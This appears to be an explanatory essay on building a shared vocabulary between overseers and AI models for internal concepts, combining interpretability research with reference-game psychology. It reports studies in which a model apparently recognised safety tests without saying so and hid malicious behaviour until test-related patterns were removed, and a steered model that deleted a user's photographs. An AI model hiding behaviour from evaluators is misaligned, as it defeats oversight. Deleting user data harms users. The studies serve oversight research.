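# How humans and AI systems might build a shared vocabulary for internal concepts

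## What would it mean for a person and an AI model to share a word for something inside the model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To turn input text into output text, a model computes long lists of numbers, and patterns in those numbers shape what it writes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies these patterns, have mostly named them with existing words such as "sentiment", "truthfulness" and "deception". Such a label can fit its pattern badly without anyone noticing.

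An overseer is a person responsible for understanding and checking what an AI model does. Overseers would like to ask a model whether it is acting on some internal pattern, tell it to stop, and find out when it acts on a pattern it never mentioned. All of this would be easier with a shared word, one that the person and the model both use for the same thing, in new cases as well as old ones. But the word's referent, the thing it picks out, is inside the model, so it is not obvious what sharing the word would mean.

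### From text to directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The list then passes through a stack of layers, thirty to fifty in a mid-sized model. Each layer computes an update from that list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this running list as a memory that all the layers share. At the start, the list encodes little more than which token is present. After the last layer, a fixed multiplication turns it into a score for every token that might come next. An activation is the state of this list at one layer, for one piece of text.

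Researchers treat an activation, which is a list of numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and they look for meaningful directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If the activation lies far along the furriness direction, the model is representing its input as strongly involving fur. Activations for different cats all score high on furriness, pointy ears and much else, so they lie near one another. The score is $w \cdot h$, computed by multiplying each number in the activation $h$ by the matching number in the direction $w$ and adding up the products.

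The simplest way to find a direction is to collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers are tempted to call the result a concept because a text's score along the direction often tracks the property, and pushing activations along the direction often changes what the model writes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers turned to the bridge.

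How far this picture holds is an open question. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that models represent all their features as directions from the weaker claim that they represent some features this way. The stronger claim has counterexamples, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim is nearly impossible to refute, and evidence for one feature in one model is little guide to other features or other models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is definite only when the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data are specified. Thinking of a model's concepts as directions is a useful working idea that will sometimes be wrong.

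### Human concepts and machine concepts

A concept here is a way of treating different cases as alike. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human concepts and machine concepts as two partly overlapping spaces. A machine concept is a pattern in a model's activations that groups cases together and affects what the model does. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart yet. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that one of these may have led the program AlphaGo to its 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. Even where the two spaces overlap, they expect close inspection to reveal differences. For example, researchers once found "sentiment" in a single unit of a network. Hewitt and colleagues would mark that word with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that nobody has shown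 it to be the human notion.

A slightly wrong human label can make a model's concept much harder to find, as happened with a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that distinguished black discs from white ones, they recovered the board with about 75% accuracy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, looked instead for "mine" and "yours", which swap colours at every turn, and reached 99%. When they changed the activations so that a disc switched owner, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Any player could have put the model's concept into words, but the first researchers had looked for a different one.

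A more everyday example is "flattery", which people use for gushing compliments and often for agreeing with someone just to please them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours in several open models: praising the user, agreeing with a user's false claim although the model could give the right answer, and agreeing with a true claim. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Praise stayed nearly at right angles to both in all layers. Pushing along any one of the three directions changed that behaviour and left the others almost unchanged. So an overseer who tells such a model to "stop flattering people" is using one word for at least two separate patterns in the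 model, and fixing one may not change the other.

### Nothing to point at

Two people who want to name an unfamiliar thing can usually look at it together. Psychologists who study how names arise give both partners the same cards, often tangrams, abstract silhouettes made of seven pieces, and if the talk goes wrong somebody can in the end hold up the card. Nobody can hold up an activation. The overseer needs an instrument to see one at all, and there are four common sorts:

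- A probe is a formula, often just a direction, that scores an activation for the presence of a concept.
- A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour.
- A sparse autoencoder feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions, which a second network learns by rebuilding each activation from only a few entries at a time.
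- A verbalizer is a model trained to turn activations into text that people can read.

An instrument for reading a model's internals can also show a concept that isn't there. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that marks when a model is about to drop a correct answer because the user objects. Their first candidate scored 0.81 on the 52 exchanges used to find it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With so many dimensions and so few examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups of examples. The same procedure easily detected a pattern that was certainly present, whether the user had objected at all.

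Models in two studies detected concepts added to their activations only some of the time, even though the activations are part of their own working. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the test, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task multiple choice, so that the model had to pick which of ten marked places in a text had received the injection. Three small open models averaged between 44% and 66%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the researchers had picked concepts that the models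 located well. Results also depended heavily on how the places were labelled, which is a problem for anyone hoping to agree on labels with a model. Llama-3.1-8B was right 72% of the time when the labels were digits in order, and 27% when they were number words in shuffled order.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the clearest example of a state that the instrument detects but the model does not report. Earlier work had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear or sadness. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of several models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials, yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the report began. The state also affected the model's choices. When it had to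 choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under sadness. Ordinary training had not connected the information about the state to the words for it, but after a little extra training, the smaller models in the study reported the state without error on new tasks.

*Verbalizable Representations* partly explains why a model can report some of its states and not others. The study split each concept's pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a small part tied to words the model might go on to say, which made up about 6% to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. The researchers asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and then swapped one sport's pattern for another's. Swapping the small part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59%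 of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. If this holds generally, a model can't report most of what it computes about a concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their inner states as mixed.

### Same cases, prediction, cause

When there is no object that both sides can point to, "we mean the same thing by this word" can make at least three different claims. It may mean that the person and the model apply the word to the same texts. It may mean that the word can be used to predict what the model will do. Or it may mean that the word names something that causes the model's behaviour, so that changing that thing changes what the model does. These claims are often true together, so they are easy to confuse.

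Suppose the overseer of a model that comments on school essays wants a word for the flattery in its comments. She reads 400 comments and marks 100 as flattering. She then uses a probe to find a direction inside the model along which 96 of the flattering comments score high, but only 5 of the other 300 do. She names this direction "glow". When she asks the model which comments glow, it produces nearly the same list. She can also tell whether a comment will be flattering by reading the score just before the model begins writing it.

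Then she subtracts the direction while the model runs. The exclamation marks disappear, but the model still writes flattering comments on 97 of the 400 essays. "What a wonderful essay!" has become "This is an essay of unusual maturity". The direction stood for a chirpy tone that nearly always accompanied flattery in these comments, and something else makes the model flatter. If the company later trains the model to write more soberly, glow will drop to zero, and she may wrongly conclude that the flattery has stopped.

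Gaps of this kind turn up in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a whole range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three open models:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the plain difference between the averages of the two sets of text, $\Sigma_W$ measures how much texts within the same set vary, and $\lambda$ is an adjustable parameter. The formula returns the plain difference when $\lambda$ is very large, but as $\lambda$ shrinks it gives less weight to dimensions along which texts in the same set vary a lot, which makes for a better detector. Sadeghi and Becker used every direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, and kept the disturbance to unrelated text equal throughout. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for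 steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection was.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested probes restricted to directions that have a large effect on later layers. The restriction substantially improved steering, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An overseer who chooses a probe for accuracy alone may therefore gain about three points of accuracy but lose much of the ability to steer the model with it.

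A word can also name a real cause that is broader than the word suggests. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B on both sides of each topic. On topics where the model had agreed with whatever the user said, the direction cut agreement with users' opinions by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Buchan had computed the direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement, so it also included some general reluctance to agree. A test that used only false or debatable claims would not have shown this.

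A pattern that causes one behaviour may not cause every related one. In *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was readable in both situations but affected only the answers to questions. An overseer who says that a word names a cause therefore has to specify which behaviour it causes.

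### What overseers want the words for

Agreement about which cases a word covers helps a lot in asking a precise question. If an overseer has checked that the model identifies flattery in drafts as people do, they can use its answer about whether a new draft contains any. A question about why the model wrote the draft is harder, because a true answer has to depend on the internal state it describes, and the experiments on injected states show that this dependence is often missing.

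A word used in an instruction needs to change the right behaviour and little else. Hewitt and colleagues see an advantage here for words over raw steering vectors, because a word can combine with the rest of the language. For example, an overseer can ask for less of something in one paragraph, or only when the user is a child. This is part of their case for inventing new words and teaching them to models.

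Hidden aims are the hardest case, because a model that has one may behave normally whenever anyone is watching. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a verbalizer to look for moments when the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They found such moments but had no independent record of what the model believed, so they tested two predictions. The verbalizer's text should mention tests more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and less often after someone rewrote a test to look more realistic. Both predictions held. *Verbalizable Representations* also tested for a causal role. When its researchers removed internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, malicious behaviour that the model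 had otherwise hidden could appear.

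## How do two people come to share a name for something that has none?

Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with reference games, in which one person, the director, describes an item and another, the matcher, picks it out from several. If the items are dogs or chairs, the director just uses the ordinary word. Tangram silhouettes have no ordinary names, so each pair has to find its own, and researchers can record every step.

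### The ice skater

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) describe the classic version in *Referring as a collaborative process*. In each of eight pairs of Stanford students, the two partners sat at separate tables with an opaque screen between them, and each had cards showing the same twelve tangrams. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's. Both could talk as much as they liked. They did this six times, and after each trial the experimenters told them about any mistakes and reshuffled both sets of cards. The six trials took about 25 minutes, and the error rate was only 2%.

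On the first trial, for example, one director said a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second it was "the person ice skating that has two arms", said with a rising tone, as if to ask whether that would do. The third description was almost the same, but without the rising tone. From the fourth trial on, the director simply said "the ice skater".

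Other pairs followed much the same course. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first two trials. The number of times a director spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

The change from "a person" to "the person" matters too, because a speaker who says "the" assumes that the listener can already tell which one is meant. On the first trial, every director described the figures without assuming this, although they knew that both players had the same set. After that, 89% of their opening remarks about a figure used "the". But in a pilot study with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away. With tangrams, the partners had to agree on what the figure looked like before they could refer to it.

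Directors' descriptions got shorter within a trial as the matcher placed cards and left fewer to tell apart, but this can't explain why they also got shorter from one trial to the next. The first description on trial six was much shorter than the first on trial one, though all twelve cards were in play both times. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each position, but on the sixth they shrank by only 0.4, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by the sixth trial the pairs relied on names they had already accepted, whatever other cards were left. Part of the slowdown was bound to happen, because an eight-word description has little room to shrink.

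The names that lasted were mostly comparisons with something familiar. Directors could also describe a figure by its geometry, as a diamond on top of a column with something sticking out to the left. On the first trial, they described 42% of the figures both ways, usually giving the comparison first and adding the geometry to make sure. By the sixth trial, 77% of references used a comparison alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that comparisons take less work, because the matcher can accept "ice skater" as one idea covering the whole figure but has to accept a list of shapes piece by piece.

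### Offering a description and accepting it

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that in conversation, the speaker presents a description and the listener has to accept it before the two can move on. Listeners can do this by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation continue. If the listener can't accept the description, one of the two has to change it. On the traditional view of reference, the speaker chooses a phrase and the listener only has to work out what it refers to, much as a reader does with a book.

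Speakers often repair their own words, changing them before anybody objects. One director, for example, said that a figure's legs pointed to the left and immediately corrected this to the right. Speakers made 85 such self-repairs on the first trial and 6 on the last.

A second way is expansion, which keeps the first description and adds to it. One director called a figure "the rabbit", and the matcher replied only with a drawn-out "uh". The director then explained that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. Matchers could also expand a description themselves. One matcher, told to look for a man reading with his book held to the left, asked whether he was "kind of standing up".

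In a replacement, the partner drops the first description and offers another. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher, whose role was to listen, asked if this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director laughed and agreed. On the next trial the director used the matcher's description, calling the figure the guy pointing to the left.

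This negotiation faded quickly. The table shows how often each kind of exchange occurred, as a percentage of the cards placed. In a one-step exchange, the director names the figure, the matcher accepts, and they go on to the next.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step exchange | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more detail | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
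| Matcher adds a detail and asks if it is right | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher offers a replacement | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The director and matcher often do less work in total if the director offers a rough description and the matcher helps to fix it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this the principle of least collaborative effort. Working out a perfect description before speaking would avoid much of the back-and-forth, but it takes time, and on the first trial the director doesn't know which descriptions the matcher will find clear.

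### Understood well enough

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how two people decide that a description has been understood. Common ground is what both partners know and know that they share, and grounding is the process of adding to it. (The philosophical problem of how symbols get their meaning from the world is also called grounding, but it is a separate problem.) The partners have done enough when both believe that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone who needs to find your house will want to be sure of the address, while someone making small talk at a party can miss most of what is said.

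Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in. The listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed but not caught the words, may have heard the words but not understood them, or may have understood. A listener can be in different states for different parts of one sentence. In a recorded conversation, a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car. She asked "have a car?" and said no only after he replied "yeah". She had apparently understood the first part of his question but not the end, and by repeating the end she showed him which part to clear up.

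A speaker can't observe these states and has to rely on evidence. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive signs, such as an "uh huh", continued attention or a fitting reply, and not just an absence of complaints. A reply is especially useful because it can expose a misunderstanding that neither side has noticed. In their example, a Marx Brothers joke, Groucho says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico asks where he should meet him. If Chico had only nodded, Groucho would have had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

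"Okay" caused the same difficulty in the card game. It could mean that the matcher was following so far, or that the matcher had found the card and put it in place. On the first trial, the players followed an acceptance with a further check or addition, such as "You've got that one, right?", on 35% of placements. By the sixth trial, they did so on 5%.

Earlier experiments by the psychologists Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer suggest that names need this kind of evidence to become short. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that, in Krauss and Weinheimer's 1964 experiment, people shortened their descriptions of a figure over time only if the listener could speak in return. In a 1966 study, people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less than people in conversation did. Practice with the figures alone would not explain why it mattered whether a listener could reply.

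### Keeping a longer name than necessary

On the evidence so far, a short name might just be the shortest phrase that works. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested this in 1996 with three experiments on ordinary objects. Brennan (1996) summarises the experiments in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*. As before, two people who couldn't see each other had to put picture cards in the same order. The key cards showed a particular shoe, dog, car and fish.

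The first set of cards had only one fish, so "the fish" was clear enough. The second set had the same fish along with others, and people had to be more specific, perhaps calling it "the rainbow fish". Then they went back to the first set. Anyone who chose the shortest clear term would have gone back to "the fish" at once.

In two experiments, speakers used the same term as before in 46% to 52% of cases, although it now gave more detail than the matcher needed. This count was strict, since even dropping the last two words of "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" counted as changing the term. On average, speakers referred to eleven other objects between one mention of a target and the next, so they weren't just repeating what they had last said.

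Conversation partners tend to settle on the same words for the same thing, which is called lexical entrainment. Brennan and Clark explain it by a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners to view and name a thing in a certain way. Different pairs made different agreements, even about familiar objects. In one of their studies, people in two different conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same object.

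The long names may have a less interesting explanation. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, point out that people often give more detail than they need to, so calling a lone fish "the rainbow fish" is weak evidence of any lasting agreement. But general wordiness doesn't explain another of Brennan and Clark's results, that people who had gone through the second set of cards four times kept the longer terms more often than people who had gone through it once.

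In the third experiment, after four rounds with the second set, some directors returned to the unique cards with the same matcher, and others with a newcomer who had never seen them. Directors with a newcomer were more likely to go back to plain words such as "fish".

Brennan gives two possible reasons. The director may remember "the rainbow fish" as something shared with the old partner, so that the old partner's presence brings it to mind. Or the newcomer may influence the choice, because someone who hasn't agreed on another name expects the plain word. When one director described "a fish with different colors", the new partner broke in with "yeah" before the description was finished, and from then on the two said "fish". On this second explanation, the director doesn't need to keep track of who knows which name, because the newcomer's impatience is enough to prompt the plain word.

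### Eighty-three pairs online

Eight pairs are enough to show that descriptions get shorter, but too few to show much about which words players keep. So Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran the game online with the same twelve tangrams and analysed 83 pairs. Players typed messages in a chat box. On each turn the director saw one figure highlighted and described it, and the matcher clicked on a figure. Both then saw whether the choice was right. Each figure came up six times. The researchers left out eight pairs who made so many mistakes that they seemed to be guessing or rushing, so the results describe pairs for whom the game more or less worked.

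The descriptions shrank again, and the matchers wrote less. In the first round, 75% of the matchers sent at least one message, and about half of their messages contained a question mark. In the last round, only 4% sent any.

Little grammatical words disappeared first. Between the first round and the last, directors dropped 94% of pronouns, 93% of conjunctions and 91% of words such as "the" and "a", but only 59% of nouns. Hawkins and colleagues suspected that directors were leaving out whole phrases, such as "with arms in front", rather than cutting the little words individually, as in a telegram. To check, they measured how far apart the dropped words were in the grammatical structure of a sentence. The average distance was 2.77 steps, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 for the same number of words dropped at random. The difference is small but reliable, so dropping whole phrases seems to be at least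 part of the explanation.

Words that set a figure apart had the best chance of becoming its name. Hawkins and colleagues counted how many of the twelve figures each director used a word for in the first round. A distinctive word such as "rabbit" might apply to only one figure, while "left" might apply to several. The most distinctive word in a first description was still there in the last round between 24% and 31% of the time, compared with between 2.5% and 6.6% for a word picked at random. But about 43% of the words in the final descriptions hadn't appeared in the first ones, and one pair who ended up with "portrait" didn't use it until the third round.

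A convention is a pairing of word and meaning that holds across a whole community. Theories of convention have long held that conventions are arbitrary, because others would have served as well, and stable once people have them. Hawkins and colleagues looked for early signs of both. They turned each description into a list of numbers that reflects what its words mean, and measured how similar the lists were. Each pair's description of a figure became more like the pair's previous one, while different pairs' descriptions of the same figure became less alike. Early on, many directors mentioned several things that a figure resembled, but each pair then kept just one, so that a person raising their arms like a choir singer became "choir singer". Several pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel" for one figure, and others had names that nobody else used.

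A computer may rate long descriptions as similar merely because averaging many words blurs their meanings. To account for this, Hawkins and colleagues added a comparison in which they shuffled words among the twelve figures before averaging. The lists of numbers might capture meanings badly, so the team also repeated the analysis with the words themselves and found the same two trends. They couldn't tell why different pairs settle on different names. Some directors may have had a favourite name from the start but held it back until they were sure the matcher would understand, while others may have had no clear preference and kept whatever happened to work.

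They also warn that tangrams may invite names because each one is a distinct object. If the items had differed only by degree, people might have settled on combinations of adjectives and other words instead. Many patterns inside a language model vary by degree, so a single noun may be the wrong goal.

### Does a name belong to the pair?

If a name is a pact between two people, it should matter who is speaking. A partner who agreed to call an object "the shiny cylinder" has a reason to keep doing so that a stranger lacks. But listeners might just remember which object the name referred to, and find that object quickly no matter who says the name. Psychologists have debated these two explanations for more than a decade, mostly using experiments that track where listeners look as they hear a phrase. *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015) reviews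 the dispute and reanalyses much of the data.

In experiments by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar in 2002, listeners found an object about 1.5 seconds faster when they already had a name for it. They were about equally fast whether they had learned the name from the current speaker or from a recording the speaker had never heard. The 50-millisecond difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In another of their experiments, listeners first heard a woman call two pictures "sportscar" and "carnation". Later they saw a car and a flower together and heard the word "car". Listeners who expected the old names would briefly look at the flower, because "carnation" starts with the same sound as "car". Listeners did show signs of expecting the old names, but no more with the original speaker than with a man who had just arrived and couldn't have known those names.

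In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) tested how listeners respond when an established name changes. Each listener worked with two speakers, who came into the room in turn. Listeners responded equally quickly to the established name from either speaker, as Barr and Keysar had found. But when "the shiny cylinder" became "the silver pipe", listeners were about 0.3 seconds slower if the new name came from the partner who had used the old one. They seem to have expected that partner to keep the old name unless there was a reason to change it, such as a different object.

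Edmundo Kronmüller and Barr then asked when this difference appears. In their 2007 experiments, listeners hesitated over a new name almost at once, whoever said it. They began to recover faster with a new speaker only after about 1.5 seconds. In a simpler version with three objects, the difference appeared after about 0.9 seconds. When listeners also had to keep a string of digits in mind, it appeared only after 2.4 seconds, and only in an unplanned analysis. People seem to react from memory first and then correct for who is talking, if they have attention to spare.

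Defenders of pacts reasonably objected that Kronmüller and Barr had used recordings, and nobody can reach an agreement with a recording. Brennan and Joy Hanna reanalyzed the data from Metzing and Brennan's live conversations and found that the difference between speakers appeared earlier, at 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, but an effect that didn't depend on the speaker still came first. In 2009, Sarah Brown-Schmidt found that an established name helped more when the original partner used it in live conversation, but this advantage disappeared when new listeners heard recordings from those sessions. William Horton and Daniel Slaten later found the same kind of advantage with recorded speakers, however, which fits the idea that a familiar voice helps people remember.

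Kronmüller and Barr pooled ten experiments and found more agreement than the dispute suggests. An established name helps a great deal whoever uses it, and somewhat more when the original partner does. This extra benefit appears very early. A change of name is less confusing when it comes from someone new, but that difference appears only later. Neither side's explanation alone accounts for all these results.

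The memory explanation also has a weak point, because it isn't clear that a partner's mere presence brings names to mind. In 2007, Horton reported that people named pictures more easily in the presence of a partner they associated with those names, even though they weren't talking to that partner. *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Picture Naming* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment, which found no such effect.

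The large effect that doesn't depend on the speaker is probably the most important one for judging whether two partners share a word. A quick and correct response shows that the listener connects the name with the object, but it is little evidence of whether the two ever agreed on anything.

### What the pairs had to work with

Players of the tangram game had the same cards and knew that they did, so they could play even when they couldn't agree on a name. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs mention a director who spoke of "your monk" and "my machine-gun" because the two partners saw the same figure differently. Each still knew which card the other meant. An overseer and a model have no equivalent of these shared cards to rely on.

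The players also found out whether they had understood each other. This happens less often than one might expect, because listeners are under some pressure to say "okay". An objection may offend the speaker, who evidently thought the description was good enough, or make the listener look slow. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore expect people to sometimes pretend they have understood and hope that things will become clear later. Players in the tangram game couldn't pretend for long, because the experimenters compared the two layouts after every trial.

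In the online version, Hawkins and colleagues found that first-round matchers chose the wrong figure 20% of the time when they had sent a message and 23% of the time when they had stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. Matchers may have written more about the harder figures, which would hide some of the benefit of talking. But a director who judged only by the conversation would have missed many errors that the matcher's click revealed. After a wrong choice, directors shortened their description of that figure less the next time it came up, and sometimes made it longer. They didn't do the same for whichever figure came next, so they weren't just being more careful in general.

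This only worked because each figure appeared more than once. When a description fails, the director needs another chance to apply that lesson, and the matcher needs another chance to show that the new description is better. Most of the gain came early, with one-step exchanges rising from 18% in the first trial to 55% in the second and 75% in the third.

Finally, both players had the same goal, and it stayed the same from the first trial to the last. In a study by Ibarra and Tanenhaus, the goal changed partway through. Nine pairs of students first picked out oddly shaped plastic pieces from a bin, without knowing what the pieces were for. Then they learned that the pieces made up an animal, which they had to build. One pair had agreed to call a piece "the wrench", but they called it "the leg" as soon as they started building, and neither of them remarked on the change. Other pairs switched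 names in the same way. On 16 occasions a piece turned out not to fit where the builders had expected, and each time they went straight back to the old name.

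## What does success in a naming game prove about meaning?

By the last trial, the students in the tangram game placed nearly every card correctly, so each pair certainly agreed on which card "the ice skater" referred to. But they may have meant different things by the phrase. Nobody tested whether they would apply it the same way to a thirteenth card, and a word that an overseer hopes to use on new cases has to pass that kind of test.

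### Codes that could have been different

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of how words can have meanings that nobody formally agreed on. He started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their choices and can match them in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to eat together and like two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, equally. Either restaurant will do, as long as both friends go to the same one.

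When a problem like this keeps coming up, people may settle into a regular solution, such as driving on the right. Lewis calls this regularity a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. There must also be an alternative, such as driving on the left, that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

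Lewis applied this to words with signalling games. A sender sees a circle or a square and says "dak" or "pim", and a receiver who can't see the shape guesses which it was. Both win if the guess is right. Two codes work perfectly. One uses "dak" for the circle and "pim" for the square, and the other swaps them. In the foreword to Lewis's book, W. V. Quine made the same point about English, where "big" could just as well have meant "small". In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had people play signalling games, and small groups quickly developed codes of this kind.

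A high score doesn't always mean that the players share a code. If the shape is a square nine times out of ten, a receiver who ignores the words and always guesses "square" will be right 90% of the time. Theorists therefore expect meaning to arise less easily when some states are more common than others. An overseer who tests a model's use of "flattering" on comments that nearly all flatter could likewise mistake a high score for shared meaning.

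Names for tangrams are less arbitrary than "dak". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely a solution was to emerge. "Ice skater" was a likely choice because both players already knew what skaters look like. Without that knowledge, they could have used the name only as a sound attached to a card.

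### Learning what a partner means

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, built a mathematical model of how partners learn each other's words. A speaker who wants to pick out the referent $r$ chooses the phrase $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L(r \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u)]\big)$$

Here $L(r \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who hears $u$ will pick $r$. Its logarithm is 0 when the listener is certain to be right and falls steeply as the probability approaches 0, so phrases that are likely to mislead score very badly. The cost grows with the number of words. Hawkins and colleagues use a separate weight to balance clarity against brevity, but it can be folded into $\alpha$ and the cost. The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best phrase, from a random choice at 0 to almost always the best one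 at high values. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the probability of each phrase is its right-hand side divided by the total for all available phrases.

Suppose a director with $\alpha = 4$ can use a single word, which the matcher would understand half the time, or a four-word description, which would work 90% of the time. Each word lowers an option's score by 0.1. The single word scores $\log 0.5 - 0.1 = -0.79$ and the description $\log 0.9 - 0.4 = -0.51$, so the director uses the description 76% of the time. After a few successful rounds, the director thinks the single word would work 90% of the time and the description 95%. The scores are now −0.21 and −0.45, and the director uses the single word 73% of the time.

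The director's estimates change because both partners update their beliefs after every round. A partner's lexicon, written $\phi$, is a complete list of which words that partner uses for which things. Neither player can see the other's lexicon, so each considers many possible ones and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\phi \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \phi)\,P(\phi)$$

$P(\phi)$ is the estimated probability, before the round, that the partner has lexicon $\phi$. $D$ consists of the intended object, the phrase and the listener's choice in that round. $P(D \mid \phi)$ is the probability of $D$ if the partner has lexicon $\phi$.

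With "dak" and "pim", every lexicon is equally likely at first, and both players have to guess. If the sender says "dak" for the circle and the receiver picks the circle, both begin to believe that "dak" means the circle. They also begin to believe that "pim" means the square, because a sensible partner would have no reason to prefer "dak" if "pim" fit the circle equally well. If the receiver picks the square instead, the receiver learns that the sender uses "dak" for the circle, while the sender learns that the receiver takes it to mean the square. Each may then adapt to the other just as the other changes. In 1,000 simulated games, the pairs still ended up with accurate codes. The model gives recent rounds more weight, so early misunderstandings don't cause trouble for long.

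The model adds a second level, $\Theta$, for what a player expects of the whole community, to explain how a name spreads beyond one pair. Each partner's lexicon is a variation on the community's, and $P(\phi)$ becomes $P(\phi \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$. One partner who says "ice skater" may have an odd way of talking, but if three partners in a row say it, the player starts to expect it from a fourth.

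Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 turns with each of the other three in succession, always with the same four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter over the turns with each partner and longer again when a new partner arrived, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first one for the partner before. People who weren't currently playing each other also came to use more of the same words. Descriptions wouldn't get longer after a change if players treated all their partners as one person, and nothing would carry over if they treated each partner as a stranger. Only the two-level model predicted both effects.

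In the simplest naming game simulations, the only meanings a word can have are the objects on display. Once both players link "dak" to the circle, they agree completely on what it means. Ordinary words also apply to things that aren't on display, so two people can agree about every object they have seen so far and still have different concepts in mind.

### Flattering or warm?

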